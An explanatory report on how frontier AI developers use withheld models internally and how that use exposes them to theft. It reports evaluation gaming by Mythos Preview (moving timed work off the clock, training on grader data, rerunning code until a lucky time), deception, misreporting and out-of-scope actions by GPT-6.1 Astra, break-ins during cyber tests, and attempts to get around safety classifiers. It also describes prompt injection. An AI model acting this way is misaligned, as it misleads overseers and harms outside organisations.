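# Internal use of a frontier AI model withheld from public release

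## What it means to withhold a model and keep using it

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time, and only a few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build them. Developers usually start selling such a model after some weeks or months of testing. A withheld model is one that its developer has finished, or nearly finished, and decided not to offer to the public, either temporarily or permanently. The developer usually keeps running the model to test it, study it, write code, and help build its successor. Internal use means any use of a model by its own developer, including safety tests and routine programming.

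Releasing a model and using it in-house are separate decisions. In early 2026, Anthropic chose to use Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable language model it had trained, in-house but not to release it. Its *System Card* (2026), the long safety document published with the model's announcement, covers both decisions. In February, Anthropic had to decide whether to give staff across the company an early version. Signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure while working on it. So, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before opening access. The model passed. Anthropic later decided not to sell it because of worries about what outsiders might do with a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

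Withholding a model from public release does not settle whether it is safe. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### What stays inside

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Running the model means loading the weights onto specialised chips and computing an output from each input, so every use requires a copy of the weights on some machine. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. Customers who send questions to the developer's servers receive answers but not the weights.

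Much internal use now goes through agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, using tools such as a command line, a browser or company accounts. An employee who starts an agent gives it some of their own access, instead of just reading an answer as they would with a chatbot.

Developers also rarely have just one version of a model to look after. They save snapshots, which are versions from particular points in training, and some of the behaviour that Anthropic described in the Mythos Preview system card came from earlier snapshots. They also keep helpful-only versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers need these because refusals hide what the model can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a trial of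 how much Mythos Preview helps people with virology protocols. One group worked with a helpful-only snapshot, another with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a third with no model. A developer that sells a model to the public can therefore also have versions of it that it would never sell, and these may be more dangerous.

### Four arrangements

A developer that holds a model back has roughly four ways to treat it, and they differ in who gets to run it.

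Sealed storage means that the developer keeps the weights but nobody runs the model. The developer can change its mind later, but until then it learns nothing more about the model and does no work with it. Restricted study means that a small named group runs the model to test or examine it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was in effect a brief restricted study. The group can include outside testers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external organisations, including government bodies, for tests of cyber capability, loss of control, harmful manipulation and weapons-related risks.

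General internal use is a much bigger step. Staff across the company, and the agents they start, use the model in daily work. Partner access lets selected outside organisations use the model, but not the public. These two often happen at the same time, as they did for Mythos Preview from April 2026. A developer can also run a restricted study of one version while the whole company works with another.

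### Mythos Preview from February to June 2026

Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, it announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic reasoned that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so it gave defenders a head start.

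Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the model through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. Although the model was officially not for sale, Anthropic set prices per token and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

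Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote that general release would have to wait for strong safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

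One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another model on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic may have gone from "yet to develop" to a public launch in a week partly because it accepted less precise safeguards. Its June post had described the hard part as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. At the launch, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientific and security work would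 also go to Opus 4.8.

The split continued after that first pair of models. The US government suspended access to both for a time through an export-control directive, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later version, again describes a public Fable and a restricted Mythos built on one underlying model. Since June, then, Anthropic has withheld unfiltered use of the weights in this line, while the public gets answers from the same weights through a filter. The months from February to June are a clearer example of a withheld model.

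Anthropic said in a footnote that its April decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements," meaning its published rules for managing catastrophic risk. Its assessment under the policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even after a general release. Anthropic withheld the model based on its own judgement about cyberattacks, and could lift the restriction at its own discretion.

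### Why developers hold models back

The best documented reason for withholding a model is dangerous capability, as in the Mythos case. A model can also fall short in alignment tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A third possible reason is that the developer's protections are not ready. The Anthropic spokesperson whom Mills quoted said that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. This was a delay in training, not release, but the reasoning is the same. OpenAI strengthened its protections for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

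These reasons call for different precautions inside the company. If the concern is misuse by outsiders, staff can use the model fairly freely as long as nobody steals it or abuses their access. If the model oversteps its authorisation, it puts the company's own systems at risk from the first day of internal use. If security is inadequate, every additional internal copy makes the problem worse.

Developers may also come to withhold models for less public-spirited reasons. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors. None of the cases above shows this happening. However, more than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 about arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous,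 and neither company has announced such a policy.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers and lawmakers mostly use the term "internal deployment", but not all of them mean the same thing by it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization." They worry about systems that nobody outside the company can examine, and they think it likely that a growing number of advanced systems will stay inside companies, possibly for as long as they are in use.

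Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately reject that definition. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks within the company, whether or not the public can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues argue that most of what outsiders want to know (how much autonomy the model has, what controls apply to it, how far it has automated research) matters just as much when the model is also publicly available.

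The two definitions come apart in ordinary cases:

| Situation | "Exclusive use" | "Privileged tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Outside: nobody has access | Outside: the model does no work |
| Staff test a held-back model and use it for nothing else | Inside | Doubtful: the model is the object of the research and carries out none of it |
| General internal use of a held-back model | Inside | Inside, if any of the work is privileged |
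| General internal use with partner access added | Outside, on a strict reading | Inside, if any of the work is privileged |
| Staff use a model that is also on public sale | Outside | Inside, if any of the work is privileged |

The exclusive-use definition has the larger gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions that many employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, a model on public sale, as their default for technical and non-technical tasks. Under the exclusive-use definition, none of this use counts as internal deployment. OpenAI evidently thinks it worth reporting, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the internal deployment of both new models. Read strictly, the definition also implies that the internal deployment of Mythos Preview ended on 7 April 2026, when partners got access, even though Anthropic's staff kept theirs.

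The privileged-tasks definition misses fewer cases, but it still excludes a withheld model that staff use only to draft emails and, arguably, one that only testers use. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model available only to its developer will very likely end up doing privileged work anyway. That is probably right for models in general internal use, but the argument is weaker for models restricted to study. They propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for systems that only or almost only the developer can access. They acknowledge that these models carry their own risk, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what such a model can do and therefore how much harm its theft could cause.

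Delaney and colleagues take a middle course, defining "internal use" to cover unreleased models and released ones that run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters. This includes the helpful-only version of a public product. The exclusive-use definition would also include that version if it counts as a separate system. For questions of theft, the plain sense of internal use is the safest, because it doesn't matter to a thief whether the stolen copy was doing privileged work.

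### How long models stay inside

There are few firm figures for how long models have been used only internally. The longest period on record among the well-known cases is GPT-4's. Delaney and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, say it had roughly six months of internal use and safety testing before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. The public dates for Mythos Preview, 24 February to 7 April, are exactly six weeks apart, though Delaney and colleagues write "at least six weeks".

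They also say that the period has shortened since GPT-4, citing GPT-5's "just three weeks of safety testing by contractors." They qualify this heavily in a footnote. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, but OpenAI may well have used the model internally for longer. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this figure how long OpenAI had GPT-5 before releasing it.

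The three figures measure different things. GPT-4's six months ended when the public could use the model. The six weeks for Mythos Preview ended when about 50 organisations got access. The general public has never had Mythos Preview, and counting to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June instead gives 15 weeks. The GPT-5 figure covers only one outside tester's part of a period of unknown length. A shortening trend is possible, and Delaney and colleagues think it is likely, but these cases can't establish one.

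## What developers use an unreleased model for

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview across much of the company when it announced the model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, covers the risk of the model acting against its developer's wishes. It lists research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards as areas of use, and describes coding and data generation as heavy uses. Testing continued during this period.

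Each use requires people to have some access to the model, which may mean only reading its outputs, or retraining it or handling its weights. The model also needs access to company resources such as code, data and chips. In some uses, people need very little access to the model, but the model needs a great deal of access to these resources.

### Testing

In an evaluation, testers give the model a task, usually with some files and tools, and score the result. Many evaluations run in a container, a closed-off software environment, so the model does not need access to the company's real systems.

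Anthropic ran one such test with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Mythos Preview received unpublished RNA sequences with a few experimental measurements, and had to predict how well other sequences would work and design better ones. Anthropic gave it a container with standard scientific software, a graphics chip, two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (chunks of text). Dyno needed only the outputs to grade the model's eight attempts, and it used the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants. On average, the model beat at least three-quarters of the participants at both prediction and design, though it did not match the best human at either.

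However, test scores can mislead. In a test of how much it could speed up language-model training, Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic dropped the flagged runs from its final scores and had people check the highest-scoring runs. Testers therefore need a full record of the model's actions as well as its final answer.

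Other tests require more access than asking the model questions and reading its answers. Anthropic recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it while it works, on a large scale. It also suppressed the internal patterns linked to the model's awareness of being tested, to see how the model's behaviour changed. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, requires more access than reading answers but less than studying the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report whether they have used methods such as fine-tuning to find out if a model can be made to fool its monitors consistently.

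### Coding and other daily work

A coding agent receives a task description, existing code and a set of tools. It changes the code and often runs the result. The employee who starts it only reads its outputs, but the agent needs permissions on real systems.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, including for work that used the company's computing resources. It did not let the model manage access controls, the settings that determine who can use which systems. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not always reliably, and was dependable on a smaller set of simpler tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in its risk analysis, so limited permissions alone could not rule them out. In rare incidents, early versions had worked around restrictions, which gave some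 support to this conclusion.

It is harder to tell how much of this work was unsupervised. Anthropic writes that staff used the model in settings "both with and without high-frequency human interaction," which could describe an agent that waits for approval every few minutes and another that runs overnight. Charnock and colleagues propose more exact disclosures of how long a model typically runs unsteered (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders could use this information to estimate how much damage a mistake might do before anyone noticed it.

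### Making data and supervising training

To generate training data, a model receives prompts in bulk and produces text for another model to learn from, such as worked solutions or sample conversations. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models, and Mythos Preview later generated training data itself.

Writing training data for a successor model requires little access to company systems, since the model only receives prompts and returns text. But the effects can last longer than those of almost any other use. The successor may learn a flaw in the data, and could pass it on if it writes data for the next model. Anthropic's risk update examines six routes to serious harm, one of which is poisoning the training data of future models. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should disclose how their internal and public models are related,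 which would help outsiders trace capabilities and behaviour across generations.

Models can also supervise training directly. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to be trained with significant supervision from other models. Those supervisors may already have been released. A developer can use a model it already sells, and often has commercial and practical reasons to prefer a cheaper one.

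### Experiments and research

A model that helps with research receives a question, some code and the results so far. It may propose an experiment, run it and analyse the outcome. For AI research, it may have access to training code, logs and large numbers of chips. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for releases of Codex itself.

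Outside testers tried an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on a machine learning problem whose solution was unpublished. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test those four. They also saw the model misjudge the quality of its ideas, test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. The result is hard to generalise in either direction because tight time limits may have held the model back, but the problem also had a clear and fairly quick signal of success, which many research questions lack.

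Developers can publish research by a model they have not released. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article in The Next Web, reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can check a Lean proof without using the model. Finished papers are less useful for judging how often a model fails or how much help it needed.

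### The fourfold productivity figure

The best-known number about the internal use of Mythos Preview comes from a staff survey. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI help at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4×. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes the matching root, which keeps a few enormous answers from dominating.)

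The survey figure has three limitations. Respondents had to estimate how they would have worked without AI, although they no longer work that way. Anthropic doesn't say how many people responded. The comparison is also with no AI assistance, although staff already had Claude Opus 4.6, so the survey didn't measure how much Anthropic gained by using its withheld model instead of the one on sale. That gain was presumably much smaller. It is easy to omit the baseline when citing the figure. Charnock and colleagues, for example, cite a mean productivity uplift of 4× without mentioning the baseline.

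Anthropic does not treat the fourfold productivity gain as a measure of how much faster AI progress has become. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and writing code faster does not increase the supply. Anthropic estimates that the observed gain speeds up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a fortyfold productivity gain doubles its pace, the exponent is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain makes progress about 30% faster. The 30% is only an illustration, because it depends on an assumed formula and on Anthropic's approximate estimate.

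A separate survey of 18 people asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said that it already could. Four more gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents said that it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and verify its own work. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with respondents would reduce the number of positive answers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold them this time.

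### Why Anthropic judged the research threshold uncrossed

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could speed up AI progress enough to compress roughly two years of it into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

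Anthropic had used a standard set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them was surely far from the threshold. Mythos Preview passed almost all of them, so the tasks could no longer settle whether it was far from the threshold. On one task, it made a piece of chip code run 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work.

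The main evidence was Anthropic's own experience. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and explored where it could automate that work. It did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made this qualitative judgement. To illustrate it, Anthropic published some of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking it to check for them. In another, the model had finished optimising a program but ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, until one ran faster by chance, and it recorded that time as a new best.

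A second line of evidence, the trend in Anthropic's capability scores, was less reassuring. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and tracks it over time for its most capable models. With Mythos Preview included, the recent trend was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint between them. Most of that range is above the doubling specified in the threshold.

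Anthropic argued that AI assistance had not caused the change. The people involved, whom it interviewed, attributed the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. This is Anthropic's most direct argument but the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company considers the research details too sensitive to publish. Some external reviewers did receive more information. Anthropic also pointed out that a trend leading up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, while the model's own contribution would show up only in its successors. That is true, but it offers no reassurance about Mythos Preview itself, because its effect could not yet be seen in the trend either way.

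The remaining arguments draw on what staff saw, starting with the gap between personal productivity and overall progress. The other is that several early claims of major independent discoveries by the model looked weaker when Anthropic examined them. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who had contributed what. Anthropic notes that this check was biased because the company followed up claims of success but not claims of failure, so it could correct exaggerated credit but could not find contributions that nobody had reported.

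The evidence that the threshold has not been crossed is reasonable but mostly private. People who work with a model every day probably notice whether it can replace a senior colleague, but they are less able to notice a moderate acceleration spread over hundreds of small tasks. Anthropic argues that this kind of acceleration is unlikely to double the pace of progress, but its argument rests largely on its own estimate of how productivity converts into progress.

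In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic reported the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers Claude models in general, including those on public sale, so it does not isolate the contribution of any held-back model. It is compatible with the April judgement, because a model can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the speed of the whole.

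OpenAI rates this kind of ability on its own scale, which is not directly comparable. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company describing GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement." The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. That possibility matters for attempts to slow AI development, since a model can speed up its developer's research without being released.

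### Security work

In security work, developers have the model look for flaws in source code or a running program. The model may produce a report, a fix or a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Anthropic used Mythos Preview for its own internal security and also gave the partners in Project Glasswing access to it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models attack the sandboxes in which it trains frontier models. These sandboxes are restricted environments without live internet access. The attacking models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The most capable model available, released or not, is the natural choice for this work because a weaker one might miss a gap that the model being trained could find.

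A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, does similar work on other people's software. OpenAI offers it only to selected security teams. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. It also helped them write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The researchers needed only the model's outputs, but these outputs are dangerous until the software's makers repair the flaws. A thief who took the exploits would not need the model's weights.

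### A starting point for later models

An unreleased model can become part of a model that its developer does release. GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. The main account comes from the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks on its own, but worse in two respects that matter when people are not watching. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it showed more deceptive behaviour and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety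 tests* reports that it sometimes turned to external tools or services when this could be unsafe.

These faults may be connected to the improvement. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. A model that learns to stop at fewer obstacles might well stop at fewer limits too. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and OpenAI said that it would investigate the cause.

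Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the model's "base architecture" for more rounds of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, as it develops later GPT-6 models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* writes that OpenAI hopes to reuse the "base model", which is the set of weights produced by the earlier, most expensive part of training. "Base model" fits better, since further reinforcement learning needs weights to work on and an architecture is only a design. Both articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they do not confirm each other.

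In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, citing it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The September reports described a plan, so they don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra was built from the 6.1 base.

The same document separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model can therefore pass the review for internal deployment and fail the one for external deployment. Jain's remark that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models released to users is consistent with this. Even if staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra for practical work, the model would not be sealed in storage while its base was being retrained, because retraining means loading the weights onto a training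 cluster and making new versions of them.

### Ranking the uses by access

Most of these uses require people only to read the model's output. The table starts with uses at this level of access, ordered roughly from those that need little from company systems to those that need a lot.

| Access people need | Use | What the model works with |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs | Generating training data | Prompts and little else |
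| Reading outputs | Most capability and safety tests | A container with files, tools and sometimes a chip |
| Reading outputs | Security work | Source code or a running program |
| Reading outputs | Coding | Company code and some of an employee's permissions |
| Reading outputs | Running AI experiments | Training code, logs and many chips |
| Fine-tuning | Testing how a model behaves after further training | New examples, and a copy of the model that training can alter |
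| Handling the weights | Studying or altering the model's internal activity | Test material and specialised research software |
| Handling the weights | Training a later model from the same base | The whole training system |

Fine-tuning requires more access than prompting, but researchers don't need a copy of the weights if the developer offers it through an internal service. A researcher submits examples, the service trains a copy of the model, and the researcher queries the result. Researchers can study activations in a similar way if the service returns the recorded numbers, but a team that designs new methods will usually want more freedom than a fixed service allows.

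A developer that wants only some of a withheld model's abilities in a successor has a cheaper alternative to the last row of the table. It can have the old model write training data for the new one, which belongs in the top row. Continuing from the base model preserves far more of the original training, but it requires the weights.

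## How internal use exposes a model to theft

Most people who use a withheld model only read its outputs, while a small number handle its weights. A thief can exploit either kind of access. If a thief copies the weights, the developer can't recall the copy, switch it off or see what the thief does with it. The developer can still cut off someone who uses the model without permission while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

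RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about the theft of model weights, explains why the weights are more valuable to a thief. Training a frontier model takes data, good algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A thief with the weights can skip all of this. To run the model, the thief needs only suitable chips and knowledge of its architecture (the design the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A current model may cost more to run than that 2024 estimate, but running a model still costs far less than training one. Delaney and colleagues add that a thief could train the model further to remove its safety measures, or use it for a rival's AI research.

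Unauthorised use is usually a smaller loss, and for a model on public sale it may amount to little more than an unpaid bill. But it defeats the purpose of withholding a model. An intruder who can send prompts to Mythos Preview can ask for the exploits that Anthropic wanted to keep from the public, as far as the account's filters allow. The intruder keeps any exploits the model has already written, even if the account is later closed.

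Prolonged use can also let someone partly steal the model. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes distillation and model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers. Both need many queries, so they are slower than copying a file and give the developer more chances to notice. RAND's experts were very uncertain how well such AI-specific methods work.

A developer can also leak information about a model without losing the weights or control over who uses it, and that information can show a thief what is worth stealing and where to look. In March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could retrieve unpublished material from its website, including draft pages and internal assets (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic kept all its website content in a central system that required no login, so anyone with the technical knowledge could request its files. *A group of users leaked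 Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fortune learned of Mythos Preview's existence this way.

### People

RAND lists 38 attack methods that could help someone steal a model's weights. Several involve insiders, such as bribing or extorting an employee, or getting the attacker's own candidate hired. Delaney and colleagues also mention insiders who act on a personal grievance or misguided ideology without being recruited by an outsider.

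Weights are harder for an insider to take than most secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and have to be moved through a computer system, where the developer may notice the transfer. A thief might therefore find an insider most useful for providing a password, a description of the network or an exception to a security rule, while someone else copies the weights.

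An insider's job determines what they can give away. A researcher who trains a successor from the same base may be able to reach the weights. A programmer who uses the model through a coding tool normally can't, but could run prompts for an outsider or lend out a login. General internal use mostly adds people with the programmer's kind of access, so it increases the chance of unauthorised use much more directly than the chance of weight theft.

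This distinction is less reassuring when the model is good at hacking. Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model is both a valuable target and a powerful tool for an insider. An employee who can only prompt Mythos Preview could, in principle, ask it to find a way past the controls around its own weights. The company's monitoring should catch such a request, but detection would be harder if the employee worked in security testing, where similar requests are routine.

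Anthropic admits that it can't fully defend against the most dangerous insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's risk report of February 2026, which places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its protection standards. Defending against them, Anthropic wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Delaney and colleagues give the example of employees who collaborate with a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff in February 2026 as well.

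RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they agreed much less about how feasible particular human methods are, such as bribery or planting a job candidate. There is therefore no agreed estimate of how often an attempt would succeed.

Contractors add to the number of people with access. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models in tests. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates that the volume of this work can be very large. The number of chats does not show how many people took part, and chatting with a model does not involve handling its weights. But a contractor's login is more useful to a thief if the usual filters are off.

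### The contractor route to Mythos Preview

The clearest public case of unauthorised access to a withheld model began with a contractor. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They first gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

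Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that one member of the group worked for a third-party contractor of Anthropic, which gave them some legitimate access to start from. The group guessed where Anthropic had put Mythos Preview by using information about the company's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that works on AI training. As far as the reports show, the group got in with that access and a good guess, without needing an advanced exploit.

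Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline describes the model as "leaked", but the article describes only use. None of these reports claims that the group copied the weights. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but this is the group's own account and would be hard to verify without Anthropic's logs. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments." According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The company said this one day after Bloomberg's report, which is early in an investigation.

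Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. A developer can stop unauthorised use, but only after noticing it, and Bloomberg seems to have reported this case before Anthropic noticed it.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen." He reasoned that thousands of people at the 40 or so partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. His reasoning is sound in general, but this leak reportedly came through a contractor rather than a partner company. Anthropic told CBS News that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models. Some outsiders would therefore have had access to Anthropic's development environments even without the partner programme.

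Lindner concluded that China had already breached the model, arguing that if a casual online group could get in, a state surely had. Nothing in the reporting directly supports this, but it isn't absurd. A state has far more resources than a Discord group, and officials told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of a public report is therefore weak evidence that no state has the model, but it doesn't support Lindner's certainty that one does.

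### Systems

A developer can keep stored weights encrypted, but a machine that runs the model ordinarily needs them in a usable form. An attacker might therefore find them on any cluster of chips that serves the model, or in the software around it. RAND describes attacks that exploit flaws in machine-learning software and attacks in which the surrounding software mishandles a prompt and runs it as code. In the second kind, an account meant only for asking questions becomes a first step towards the weights.

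Evaluation adds more systems, often built quickly and connected to outside tools. A mistake in one of these connections can go unnoticed because everyone believes the test is sealed off. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, wrongly treating everything they could reach as part of the exercise. The models, which included Mythos 5 and an internal model, used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

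Anthropic found that no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, so these incidents were not thefts, and the harm fell on other organisations. They still matter for theft because they revealed connections to the open internet that the tests' designers had not intended. A network path that carries an agent's commands out of a test can also carry out any valuable data in the test environment. These environments may not have held model weights, since most tests only need to send prompts to a model that runs elsewhere.

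Agents create a less familiar problem because they often work with their user's login or access key. An outsider who steers an agent can then act with that employee's permissions without learning the password. One way to steer an agent is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. The agent may treat the hidden instructions as part of its task and, for example, copy an internal file to an address the attacker controls.

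In 2024, RAND's analysis of weight theft included prompt injection only where it leads to code execution, because other kinds seemed less likely to form part of a theft. That was reasonable when most people used language models as chatbots, but it is harder to defend now that agents routinely run code and use company accounts. A hijacked agent still can't hand over the weights if its user has no access to them, but it might give the attacker a credential that helps reach them.

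Agents can also weaken a barrier without any attacker. While monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) or network restrictions. More rarely, it tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. In each case, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

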